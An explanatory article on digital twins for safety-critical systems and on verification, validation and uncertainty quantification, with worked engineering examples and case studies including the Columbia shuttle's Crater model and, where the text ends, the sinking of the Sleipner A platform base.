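# Why digital twins for safety-critical systems need uncertainty quantification, and how verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) provides it

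## What is a digital twin, and what does VVUQ mean?

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a single jet engine or a single patient's tumour. Its users update it with data from that system, use it to predict what the system will do, and act on the predictions. Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) are the checks that establish how far to trust those predictions. They were developed for ordinary computer simulation, and applying them to digital twins raises some new difficulties.

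Digital twins have no single agreed definition. A careful one comes from *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The report defines a twin as a virtual representation that mimics a system's structure, context and behaviour, is updated with data from the system, can predict beyond the data already collected, and informs decisions. It adds that two-way interaction between the virtual and the physical is central. It also counts the sensors as part of the physical counterpart (the real system that the twin represents), so a failing thermometer is a change in the counterpart, not in the model.

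The two-way interaction separates a twin from an ordinary simulation. A designer's simulation of an engine type needs no data from any engine in service, and it gives the same answer for the same inputs however worn a particular engine is. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) places two stages, the digital model and the digital shadow, between the simulation and the twin. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these categories by the direction of data flow and whether the flow is automatic.

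| | From the physical system to the model | From the model to the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | none needed | none needed |
| Digital model | by hand | by hand |
| Digital shadow | automatic | by hand |
| Digital twin, strict sense (Chen and colleagues) | automatic | automatic |
| Digital twin, National Academies | automatic or through people | automatic or through people |

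The last two rows classify a common case differently. If an engineer reads a model's forecast and then orders a repair, the model is a shadow under the strict scheme but still a twin under the National Academies' definition. The broader definition suits safety work better because a person often has to approve the action. Under either definition, complete loops are rare in the literature. Chen and colleagues cite a review in which fewer than 10% of digital twin studies demonstrated any feedback from the virtual side to the physical one, and experts repeatedly told the National Academies that publicity about twins outweighs the evidence of success.

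### Where the term came from

The concept of a digital twin is older than the name. *Digital Twin* (Grieves and Vickers, 2017) traces it to a slide that Michael Grieves presented to industry at the University of Michigan in 2002. The slide showed a real space, a virtual space and information flowing between them in both directions. Grieves first called this the Mirrored Spaces Model, and later the Information Mirroring Model. According to *Digital and Physical Twins*, John Vickers of NASA coined the term "digital twin", and *Digital Twins* (Vickers, 2022) dates its appearance to a 2010 NASA technology roadmap. NASA also claims that the Apollo programme used the idea, though not the term. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, engineers used several simulators to reconstruct the failure and explore what to do next.

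NASA's early definition described the twin as an "integrated multiphysics, multi-scale, probabilistic simulation" of a vehicle or system. A probabilistic simulation returns a range of outcomes with their probabilities, whereas a deterministic one returns a single number. The reasons for wanting a twin also concerned uncertainty. In *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles*, Glaessgen and Stargel (2012) argued that existing methods of certifying and maintaining vehicles relied on statistical distributions of material properties and on an assumption that test conditions resemble those in service. Future vehicles would be lighter, carry higher loads and stay in use for longer, so they wanted a model that mirrored the life of each individual vehicle.

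Some later definitions omit the word "probabilistic". Grieves and Vickers leave it out of theirs, which also covers products that nobody has built yet. The National Academies' 2024 definition omits it too, although the committee wrote elsewhere in the same report that a twin without serious consideration of VVUQ "is not trustworthy".

### Once round the loop

Aircraft engines were among the first subjects of digital twins and remain the easiest example to follow. The loop starts with measurements. GE Aerospace was collecting data on every flight from all 44,000 of its engines in service, according to AIN's *GE Aerospace Expands Scope of Artificial Intelligence Support* (2024). Each GE engine has about 100 sensors, according to MITRE's *Understanding and Utilizing Digital Twins for NAS Research* (2022).

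A maintenance planner wants to know an engine's health, which engineers describe by the efficiency of each main component and the amount of gas that passes through it. No sensor measures either one directly, so engineers have to infer them from temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation*, a study with the French engine maker Safran, Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues (2026) simulated engines with seven sensor readings and ten unknown health values. With so few readings, quite different states of wear can produce nearly the same data.

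A standard tool for this step is the Kalman filter, which rests on two equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ) + v  and  yₖ = h(xₖ) + w

Here x is the list of health values at time step k, f describes how health changes from one step to the next, y is the list of sensor readings, and h is the engine model that turns health into readings. The random terms v and w represent unpredictable wear and sensor noise, respectively. At each step, the filter uses f to predict health from the last estimate, then uses h to predict the sensor readings. It compares these with the actual readings and shifts the health estimate by part of the difference. The shift is large if the prediction is uncertain and the sensors are precise, and small in the opposite case. The state estimate therefore already depends on sensible values for both uncertainties.

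The next step is the prediction, usually of remaining useful life in flight cycles (one cycle is one flight). In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026) predicted it for simulated engines from 13 sensor readings averaged over the cruise. Their typical error on the test engines was 8.4 cycles for engines with several faults at once and 11.5 cycles over all types of fault. They also withheld one type of fault at a time from the training data. For engines in which only the fan was wearing out, the error then rose to 19.6 cycles, and it was in the dangerous direction, because the predicted life stayed high as the real life ran down. Nobody could have foreseen this from the overall error of 11.5 cycles. Cruise readings carry too little information about the fan for any set of three sensors to isolate its condition.

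The prediction then informs a decision. Henry and colleagues list three questions to answer when there is an alert at the gate: how much life remains, which part is degrading, and whether the answer is good enough to support a decision about airworthiness. At GE, an alert goes to the airline's maintenance team. GE Aerospace also uses a digital twin model to forecast the scope of a repair and the parts it will need, months before the engine reaches the workshop. The company says people still make the decisions.

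Maintenance completes the feedback loop between the twin and the engine by changing the engine. In simulations by Leyli-Abadi and colleagues, a shop visit undid between 60% and 80% of the accumulated wear. The next flight's data then come, in effect, from a different engine than the one the model last represented, which is one reason the checks on a twin need repeating throughout its life.

In MITRE's simple description of GE's practice, an engine needs servicing if its sensor data do not match its digital twin. But a drifting sensor, a programming error, or a model that was never accurate for a hot, dusty airport could also cause a mismatch, and engineers use VVUQ to tell these causes apart.

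### The three checks

The usual definitions come from the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), and the National Academies adopted them for digital twins.

Verification determines how accurately a program solves the equations of its mathematical model. It consists of code verification, which looks for mistakes in the program, and solution verification, which estimates the numerical error in a particular result. The 2024 report quotes the definition with "whether" instead of "how accurately". The older wording is better because the National Research Council insists that neither verification nor validation is a yes-or-no matter.

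Validation is the process of determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses, and so whether its equations are the right ones for the job. The accuracy required depends on the use. A model of a turbine casing might be accurate enough to choose the month of an inspection but far too rough to decide whether the engine may run close to the casing's temperature limit.

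Uncertainty quantification (UQ) estimates how far off a prediction could be. It aims to account for every source of uncertainty and to work out how much each one contributes. The result may be an interval or a full probability distribution.

All three apply to a stated quantity of interest, which is the predicted number the decision depends on, such as the casing's peak temperature. A model can predict the casing's average temperature correctly and still miss a hot spot, so a favourable result for one quantity cannot be assumed for another.

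An example adapted from the National Research Council shows that the checks are also separate from each other. The quantity of interest is the time a bowling ball takes to fall 100 metres, but the only tower available is 60 metres high. The model has a constant acceleration g and no air, so a fall from height H takes t = √(2H/g). If g could be anything from 8 to 12 m/s², the predicted time is between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds. Drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 metres are then timed with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 second, meaning that the timing errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 second and stay within 0.2 second about 95% of the time. Estimating g from these drops narrows the predicted time for 100 metres to about 4.5 seconds, with a standard uncertainty of about 0.08 second. A test drop from 60 metres, which was not used to estimate g, agrees with the model.

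If a basketball is dropped instead of the bowling ball, the program solves the same equation just as exactly, so it still passes verification. But the equation leaves out air resistance, which hardly affects a bowling ball and slows a basketball a great deal. With ordinary values for drag, the basketball takes about 6 seconds to land, so the model fails validation. The uncertainty of 0.08 second doesn't include this error, which is about twenty times larger, because it was computed only from doubt about g.

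A program can also pass a validation test without giving what the National Research Council calls the "right answer for the right reason". Suppose the programmer computes the fall in steps of 0.2 second and moves the ball, in each step, at the speed it had when the step began. The computed ball is always slightly too slow, so its fall takes about 0.1 second too long. Air resistance, which the program's equation leaves out, delays a real basketball by roughly 0.05 to 0.15 second over the first 10 or 20 metres. In short drops, the two errors roughly cancel and the program agrees with the stopwatch. From 100 metres, it is wrong by about a second and a half.

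A program that passes both checks may still print only "4.5 seconds". Someone who needs 4.4 seconds to get clear of the landing spot cannot tell from that number how likely the ball is to hit them.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatory uncertainty is natural variability that more knowledge does not remove, such as the gusts an aircraft will meet on its next flight. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more information can reduce it. The conductivity of a casing's alloy, for instance, is uncertain until somebody measures it. In the falling-ball example, the uncertainty about g was epistemic, and five timed drops removed most of it.

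A single failure probability doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from random variation or from lack of knowledge. The National Research Council imagines a factory whose process makes 10% of its weapons defective at random, and a weapon design based on untested science, with a 10% chance that the science is wrong and no weapon works. Any one weapon has a 10% chance of failing in both cases. But in a stockpile of 100, random defects would leave about 90 working weapons, while the untested science would leave either 100 or none. The second pattern is the greater concern for a fleet of aircraft that share one flawed model, because they could all fail together, and an average failure rate does not reveal that risk.

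### A warning about vocabulary

Software engineers use "verification" and "validation" more broadly. For them, verification usually means checking a product against its written specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Neither has to involve equations or physical measurements. An engine-monitoring program may meet every requirement on speed, file formats and alarms and still contain a temperature model that nobody has compared with an engine. The broader usage also appears in writing on digital twins. Grieves and Vickers, for example, describe systems engineers who have "verified and validated the requirements". Henry and colleagues mention another kind of verification, formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program obeys stated rules. They designed their model to permit such a proof but did not carry one out.

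Good software practice is still necessary, and the National Research Council assumes it is in place before code verification begins. But a supplier who calls a twin "verified" may mean that it was checked against a specification or against the equations, so it is necessary to ask which.

### What is at stake, and who decides

A system is safety-critical if its failure, or a wrong decision about it, can kill or injure people. It is mission-critical if its failure can end the mission or stop an essential operation, even if it harms no one. A turbine disc that could burst beside a passenger cabin is safety-critical, and the only radio on an uncrewed space probe is mission-critical. Spence (2024) writes in *Unlocking the Promise of Digital Twins* that decision-makers particularly need to know they can rely on a twin's output in these uses. The amount of evidence they demand varies by industry.

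Whether a person reviews the prediction before it is acted on also matters. In decision support, the twin supplies a forecast and a person decides what to do, as when a doctor chooses a treatment or an airline chooses a repair date. In automatic control, the twin's output acts directly on the physical system; the National Academies give an autonomous vehicle and a wind farm as examples. An engineer can order an inspection before acting on a doubtful forecast if the forecast comes with some indication of how doubtful it is. An automatic controller acts without such a check, so its designers have to build an allowance for error into the control rule.

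## Why is a single best estimate not enough for a safety decision?

Suppose the digital twin of a turbine casing forecasts that the casing will peak at 560 °C on the next flight. The limit is 600 °C, and for simplicity any excess counts as a failure. Whether the 40 °C margin is enough depends on how far off the forecast could be.

This example assumes that the forecast errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. If the best estimate is 560 °C and the standard deviation of the errors is 10 °C, the 600 °C limit lies four standard deviations above the forecast, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.003%, or 1 in 32,000. If the best estimate is the same but the standard deviation is 25 °C, the limit is only 1.6 standard deviations away, and the chance is about 5.5%, or 1 in 18.

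Suppose a failure costs 100 times as much as a precautionary shutdown. If p is the probability of failure, running the engine costs, on average, 100p times as much as shutting it down, so the two choices cost the same when p = 1%. With a standard deviation of 10 °C, the operator should keep the engine running, but with one of 25 °C, the operator should shut it down. The decision changes at about 17 °C, and an operator who sees only "560 °C" cannot tell whether the standard deviation is above or below that.

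Many safety rules cap the probability of failure instead of assigning failure a cost. Suppose the cap is 1 in 10,000. The casing passes if the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 °C, but that result depends heavily on the distribution's shape far from its centre. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it gives a 0.3% chance of exceeding the limit, about 100 times the normal figure. That breaks the cap, though it is still below the 1% break-even point. If the operator knows nothing about the shape, even the 1% test is in doubt, because Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the chance is at most 1/(1 + 4²), or 5.9%. Checking the shape directly at four standard deviations would take tens of thousands of comparisons between forecasts and measurements, which few twins have.

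### What an uncertainty estimate adds

Safety decisions depend on margins and rare outcomes, so a model's typical error can be a poor guide to its safety. A casing temperature model that is usually within 5 °C but predicts 50 °C too low on hot days is more dangerous than one that is always within 15 °C. Chen and colleagues found that developers commonly judge surrogate models, the fast approximations inside many twins, by their accuracy in offline tests rather than by what they contribute to decisions.

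A good uncertainty estimate also shows users when they are applying a model to conditions in which it hasn't been tested. If engineers have compared the casing model with measurements only in temperate climates, its stated uncertainty should widen when the engine flies from a desert airport. This matters most for machine-learning models, which can fail without visible signs on inputs unlike their training data. Not every method of estimating uncertainty detects such conditions reliably.

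Breaking the uncertainty down by source shows which measurement would help most. The squares of independent standard deviations add, so a total of 25 °C could consist of 24 °C from the alloy's unmeasured conductivity and 7 °C from the sensors (24² + 7² = 25²). Perfect sensors would reduce the total only to 24 °C, whereas measuring the conductivity would reduce it to 7 °C. Measuring the conductivity would also move the forecast up or down. In about one case in six, the new forecast would show that the casing is too hot to run under the 1% rule. In the other five, the engine could keep flying, but without the measurement the operator would have to shut it down in all six. *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) applies this idea to twins built from several submodels. The method starts the simulation from the system's observed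 state, forecasts a performance figure, and estimates how much each submodel contributes to the forecast's uncertainty.

People also need to know when to overrule a twin. Thelen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin*, recommend that experts examine low-confidence predictions before anyone acts on them, if the decision can wait. In their example, a very noisy measurement that doesn't resemble the training data causes a diagnostic model to raise a false alarm about a pump with plenty of life left, and the maintenance crew services it unnecessarily. If the model also reports low confidence, engineers can first check whether the readings make physical sense. In safety-critical systems, a false all-clear is usually worse than a false alarm. It is also harder to catch, because people have little reason to question a reassuring prediction unless they are warned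 that its confidence is low.

### Why twins need it more than other models

These arguments hold for any model behind a safety decision, but *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of the National Academies report quoted earlier, explains why they are stronger for digital twins. A twin has to make predictions beyond the data already collected, where nobody can yet check them. Its physical counterpart and its model both change, so an earlier validation may no longer apply. The twin's output also changes the system that supplies its input, and the committee warns that this coupling may create new instabilities. The committee therefore wants every prediction to come with a confidence level.

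The committee concludes that a twin without serious VVUQ is not trustworthy. Even if an unchecked twin happens to be accurate, its users have no grounds for relying on it. The committee admits that rigorous VVUQ may be difficult to achieve across every part of a complex twin, and that building it in "will almost certainly slow progress".

Operators also rely on a twin repeatedly, so small risks add up. If the error in the casing forecast is random and independent on each flight, a 0.003% risk of overheating per flight becomes about 3% over 1,000 flights. If the error comes from a wrong conductivity value, it is the same every time, so repeating the same flight adds almost no risk. But if the value is wrong enough, the casing overheats on every flight, including the first. The standard deviation is 10 °C in both cases, so an operator planning for the engine's whole life also needs to know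 which kind of uncertainty it describes.

In addition, a twin represents one individual system, whose failures may be too rare to learn from. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can directly check a predicted temperature at a place with no sensor, or a predicted range of outcomes when the system produces only one. For example, one safe landing is not enough to tell whether an engine's risk of failure was 1 in 18 or 1 in 32,000.

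The Artemis II lunar mission of April 2026 had the same problem. It carried four astronauts in an Orion capsule, and an earlier Orion had returned from the uncrewed Artemis I flight with a damaged heat shield. The day before re-entry, a NASA associate administrator expressed "high confidence" in the Artemis II shield, as Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* reported. One expert had told Scientific American that the risk of a heat-shield failure was between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. The crew landed safely, but this does not settle the disagreement, because even a 1 in 5 risk left an 80% chance of success. The inspection afterwards was more informative because it could measure the damage to the shield. Early analysis found less damage than on Artemis I, according to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I*.

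### The loss of Columbia

In 2003, NASA managers received a model's reassuring conclusion without a usable account of how uncertain it was, and seven astronauts died. The model, called Crater, was a single equation for impact damage with no live data from the vehicle, so it was not a digital twin. But engineers used it as they might use a twin, to judge the condition of a particular space shuttle during its mission.

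About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure, and the shuttle broke up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs what happened between the foam strike and re-entry.

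Cameras had recorded the strike, but none showed clearly where the foam hit. A group of NASA and contractor engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, studied the possible damage. For the heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the wing, a Boeing engineer used Crater. The equation began in 1966 as a statistical fit for micrometeoroid damage to metal, and engineers adapted it to the shuttle's tiles between 1979 and 1985:

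p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × D^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration. L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the projectile, V is its speed at right angles to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and D are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 is empirical, so the equation's accuracy depends on the quality of the tests behind it.

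| Input | Validated range | Value used for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam's shape, density and speed were within the limits, but its volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece. Nobody had tested larger pieces because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle. The tests had also used single tiles, not groups of tiles as they sit on the wing. The engineer had used Crater only twice before and had reservations about applying it here, but did not consult the more experienced analysts at another Boeing office.

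Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself. If this was right, the wing might burn through during re-entry. The team discounted the result for two reasons. In tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the tests produced, so engineers considered it "conservative", meaning that it tended to overestimate damage. The equation also leaves out a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, which the engineers expected to stop the foam. Both reasons were plausible, but the board found that the team had neither theory nor experiments to support its conclusion for a piece this large.

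The front edge of the wing is made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a tough composite, instead of tiles. The team assessed these panels with a separate equation, similar to Crater, that engineers had checked in 1984 against tests with small cylinders of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate the panels at impact angles above 15 degrees. Another analysis traced the possible paths of the foam and produced 15 strike locations. Twelve were on tiles and one was on the front edge, with an impact angle of 21 degrees.

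The one leading-edge case was therefore over the threshold. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. Some were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels further, and the team concentrated on the tiles. After the accident, investigators fired a 1.67-pound block of foam at a leading-edge panel from another shuttle, at 777 feet per second and an angle of about 25 degrees. It made a hole roughly 16 by 17 inches.

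On 24 January the team presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed engineering support for the mission. The engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that they were using Crater far outside its database. Their slides were less clear. One was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Its last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, an early overestimate, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The board recounts that Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information, later suggested replacing "Conservatism" with "Irrelevance of Two Models".

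This briefing took 40 minutes. An hour later, McCormack summarized it in about three minutes, without slides, for the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the foam, where it had hit and at what angle. But he gave no range of outcomes and did not mention that the foam was hundreds of times larger than Crater's test pieces. He also said they saw no issue if the foam had hit the leading edge, but he did not mention the 15-degree threshold. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, concluded that the damage could be repaired after landing. The strike does not appear in the official minutes.

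### What uncertainty quantification could have changed

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers should have given managers "a quantifiable range of uncertainty and risk analysis", and that managers should have demanded it. Suitable tools were in routine use.

The simplest check, comparing Crater's inputs with its tested ranges as in the table above, would have shown that Crater could not support a firm conclusion in either direction. No statistical method could have turned its output into a reliable probability, because no tests had been run at anything close to the right scale. An honest range of possible outcomes would have been very wide and would have included the loss of the crew.

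A rough calculation shows why such a range matters. If the 15 strike locations were equally likely and the foam had an even chance of piercing the leading edge, the risk from that one case would be 1 in 30, or about 3%. No evidence supports either assumption, but the team had none for a much lower figure either. A possible 3% risk to seven lives would have been a strong reason to inspect the wing.

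The engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit because the location of the strike was so uncertain, but managers did not pursue the requests. Better information could have been useful, because NASA found in a study for the board that it could have readied the shuttle Atlantis for a rescue by 10 February, five days before Columbia's crew would have run out of the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air. The plan required NASA to establish before the seventh day of the flight that the damage was potentially catastrophic, and to launch without delays. Photographs may not have been essential. Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings* states that the information available about the impact during the mission was adequate to determine its effect on both the tiles and the panels. If so, a sound model or test of foam against the panels would have been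 at least as useful as better photographs.

It is much less certain that managers would have acted on a wide range of uncertainty. Foam had hit shuttles for years without causing a disaster. After a large piece broke off in October 2002, part of the rationale for continuing to fly was that no dangerous damage had occurred in 112 flights. Ham called this rationale "lousy" in an email. If every flight carried the same risk, 112 safe flights would rule out, at 95% confidence, only risks above about 2.6% per flight. The relevant record was also much shorter, because investigators identified only six earlier flights that had lost foam from the same part of the tank. At the same confidence level, six safe returns are compatible with a risk of up to 39% on each such flight.

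Managers also required the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. The engineers could not prove danger without the inspection they were requesting, so greater uncertainty made action less likely. Pressure to meet the launch schedule and the silence of safety staff made action even less likely. Uncertainty quantification would have helped only if managers had also agreed on what to do when the range of outcomes included disaster. NASA later wrote a standard for models and simulations, in part to improve how their results are reported to decision-makers.

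### Do safety factors already cover the uncertainty?

Engineers used safety factors and conservative models to build safe bridges and boilers long before anyone computed the uncertainty of a simulation. A part with a safety factor of 1.4 can withstand 1.4 times the greatest load expected in service, and a conservative model overstates the danger. If these methods already allow for the unknown, a separate uncertainty analysis may add expense without changing the decision.

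For familiar designs, this objection is often right. A safety factor works well without the exact shape of the distribution's tail if the materials and loads are familiar, tests have confirmed the part's strength, and extra strength costs little. Similarly, if the casing model has overstated the temperature in every relevant test and still predicts less than 600 °C, the operator can run the engine without calculating a probability.

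But the margin required depends on the uncertainty. To meet a cap of 1 in 10,000 with normal errors, the casing needs a margin of 37 °C if the standard deviation is 10 °C, and 93 °C if it is 25 °C. The 40 °C margin in the example is enough in the first case but less than half of what the second requires. A fixed margin therefore contains an implicit estimate of the uncertainty, which may be out of date or may never have applied to this engine. Operators may also want a twin so that they can reduce the margin by running hotter or inspecting less often. They then lose some of the safety factor's protection, and need evidence that the twin's forecasts are good enough to replace it.

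A safety factor can also be wrong. The space shuttle's bolt catchers, which trapped the pieces of large bolts broken by explosive charges in flight, were required to have a safety factor of 1.4. NASA approved the design by extrapolating from 24-year-old tests of a significantly different model. When the board investigating the Columbia accident ordered new tests, one catcher failed at 44,000 pounds, although a fired bolt produced 46,000. On those figures the real factor was 0.956, so the catcher could not reliably hold the bolt. The sample was small, and the board thought it unlikely that bolt catchers had contributed to the accident.

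Calling a model "conservative" is also a claim about the direction of its error, and it holds only where someone has tested it. Crater overstated the damage from projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, but this did not establish that it would do the same for one of 1,200 cubic inches. The accident did not show whether it would, because the fatal damage was to the leading edge and not to the tiles. As with accuracy, a model that is conservative for one quantity of interest may not be conservative for another.

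People also learn to discount a model that they know exaggerates, and a conservative model protects them only if they act on its warnings. The engineers set aside Crater's warning partly because the model had a reputation for overstating damage.

A margin is more convincing if the evidence for it does not depend on the model in doubt. Before Artemis II, Charles Camarda, an astronaut on the first shuttle flight after Columbia, compared a tool for predicting cracks in Orion's heat shield with Crater. He objected that the tool was not based on physics. According to Behind the Black, a blog about spaceflight, NASA engineers had presented data showing that Orion's hull could survive re-entry even if the heat shield failed entirely. If they were right, the crew's survival did not depend on the crack predictions. But the safety case then depended entirely on the claim about the hull, which needed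 evidence that covered re-entry without a working heat shield.

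## Does the program solve its equations correctly?

The 560 °C forecast for the turbine casing comes from a program that solves the equations of heat flow. No computer can solve them at every point in the metal, so the program divides the casing into a grid of small cells and calculates one temperature for each. Even if the equations describe the casing perfectly, the result can be wrong because the code contains a mistake, which code verification addresses, or because the cells are too large, which solution verification addresses.

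### Tests with known answers

Programmers begin with tests that suit any software. A unit test runs one small piece of the program on an input with a known answer, such as converting 600 °C to 873.15 kelvin. A regression test compares the program's output with that of an earlier version, to check whether a change in one place has altered results elsewhere. Regression tests are easy to repeat, but they find only new mistakes, because a program that repeats an earlier version's mistake still matches its output.

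To check a program's output, testers need a problem whose exact solution they know. Roy (2004) points out in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* that complicated equations have few exact solutions, and that those available often involve large simplifications. One example is the flow of a fluid between two parallel plates, one of which slides. The fluid's speed changes linearly across the gap, so the diffusion term, which contains the second derivative of the speed, is zero everywhere. A program with a mistake in that term could still give the right answer.

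The method of manufactured solutions works backwards. The tester chooses a solution first, then alters the equation until the chosen function solves it exactly. Suppose a simplified casing cools after shutdown at a rate proportional to T, its temperature above the surroundings. In suitable units of time t, the equation is

dT/dt = −T

The tester chooses T = t³. Its rate of change is 3t², but the equation requires −t³, so the two sides differ by 3t² + t³. Adding this difference as a source of heat gives

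dT/dt = −T + 3t² + t³

and T = t³ solves the new equation exactly. The tester adds the same source to the program, starts it from T = 0 and compares its answer at t = 1 with the exact value, which is 1. No real casing would heat up like this, but the test concerns only the mathematics. The original cooling equation is easy to solve anyway. The method is useful because the same steps work for equations that nobody can solve, since differentiating a chosen function is far easier than finding an unknown one.

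A cubic keeps the arithmetic short, but Roy recommends sines and exponentials because their derivatives do not vanish, so every term in the equation gets tested. No term should be so large that it hides a mistake in another. The chosen solution must also stay within the code's limits; for instance, temperature must stay positive if the program takes its square root.

### Why a small error is not enough

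The program advances in time steps of length h. Suppose it is meant to use, in each step, the average of the rates of change at the start and the end. For small steps, the error of this method is proportional to h². More generally,

error ≈ C × hᵖ

where C is a constant and p is the order of accuracy. Mathematicians derive the formal order by analysing the method on paper. Testers find the observed order by running the program twice, with one step r times as long as the other:

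p = ln(E_coarse ÷ E_fine) ÷ ln r

Here E is the error against the exact solution. The same formulas apply to a grid in space, with h as the cell size.

Now suppose the programmer mistakenly computes the cooling term using only the temperature at the start of each step. The errors at t = 1 are as follows.

| Number of steps | Error of the correct program | Error of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
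| 100 | 0.0032% | 0.40% |
| 200 | 0.0008% | 0.20% |
| 400 | 0.0002% | 0.10% |

A tester who accepts any error below 1% would pass both programs. But doubling the number of steps should divide the error by four, and in the faulty program the error only halves. The observed order is 1 instead of 2, so the program is not carrying out the method its designers intended. With enough steps it would still approach the right answer, but users who assume it is second-order when they estimate its error on a real problem will get an estimate about three times too small.

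Roy ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: an expert's opinion that the output looks right, a small error against a known solution, an error that shrinks as the grid gets finer, and an error that shrinks at the expected rate. The last test misses few mistakes. However, computers also round numbers and often stop an iterative calculation before it has fully settled, which adds errors that can distort the test. Roy advises keeping both at least 100 times smaller than the error under study.

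Developers use the method on full-scale engineering programs. SU2's *Method of Manufactured Solutions for Compressible Navier-Stokes* documents such a test of an open-source program for gas flow, whose solver is meant to be second-order. Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, show that the procedure can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They also give examples of mistakes it can't expose. A mistake that only slows the program, for example, leaves the order unchanged. So does a wrong conductivity in the input file, because the program still solves the equations correctly, though for a different metal than intended.

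### Estimating the error of a real forecast

For the real casing, nobody knows the exact solution, so the error has to come from comparing grids. Call the results on the fine, medium and coarse grids f₁, f₂ and f₃, with each grid r times finer than the next. If the errors follow C × hᵖ, the change from one grid to the next shrinks by a factor of rᵖ each time. That gives the observed order without an exact solution, by a formula that MDO Lab's *Grid Refinement Study* also uses:

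p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) ÷ (f₂ − f₁)] ÷ ln r

Richardson extrapolation then estimates the result on an infinitely fine grid:

f* = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) ÷ (rᵖ − 1)

The grid convergence index (GCI) turns the size of that last correction into an error band, with a safety factor F:

GCI = F × |f₁ − f₂| ÷ (rᵖ − 1)

Suppose three grids, each twice as fine as the last, give peak casing temperatures of 548, 557 and 559.25 °C. The changes are 9 °C and 2.25 °C, a ratio of 4, so p = ln 4 ÷ ln 2 = 2. The extrapolated temperature is 559.25 + 2.25/3 = 560 °C. With the customary safety factor of 1.25 for three grids, the index is 1.25 × 0.75, or about 0.9 °C. Engineers often express the index as a percentage of f₁, but degrees are better here because a percentage of a Celsius temperature means little.

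Engineers usually expect the band to contain the exact solution about 95% of the time, based on experience with test problems rather than a proof. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard uncertainty is about half the index, or roughly 0.5 °C. This is negligible beside the 10 or 25 °C of total uncertainty in the earlier examples, since combining it with an uncertainty of 10 °C gives only 10.01 °C.

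The coarsest grid alone gives 548 °C, which is 12 °C too low and therefore understates the risk of overheating. If the standard deviation from all other sources is 20 °C, a forecast of 548 °C means about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 600 °C, so under the 1% rule the operator keeps the engine running. With the extrapolated 560 °C, the chance is 2.3%, and the operator should shut the engine down.

### When the method fails

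These formulas hold only in the asymptotic range, where the grid is fine enough for a single term to dominate the error. Outside that range, they can give meaningless results. For example, if the three grids gave 548, 557 and 555 °C, the changes between grids would have opposite signs, and the formula for p would require the logarithm of a negative number.

Accidental agreement is more dangerous because it looks like success. Results of 548, 557 and 557.1 °C would give an observed order p of about 6.5 and an index of about 0.001 °C. An analyst who didn't check p would report almost no numerical error. But a second-order method doesn't normally converge that fast, so the sensible conclusion is that the grids are too coarse to support any estimate.

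Sudden jumps in the solution also make the method less reliable. Near a shock wave in a gas, the error often shrinks only in proportion to h, even if the program is second-order elsewhere. In some models of solid parts, the calculated stress at a sharp inner corner keeps rising as the grid gets finer because it has no finite value to converge to. The engineer then has to round off the corner in the model or choose a different quantity of interest.

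### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger during a submersion test. The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells. The triangular gaps between them, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with water, so their walls had to withstand the water's pressure. One wall failed under about 65 metres of water, and the base sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped.

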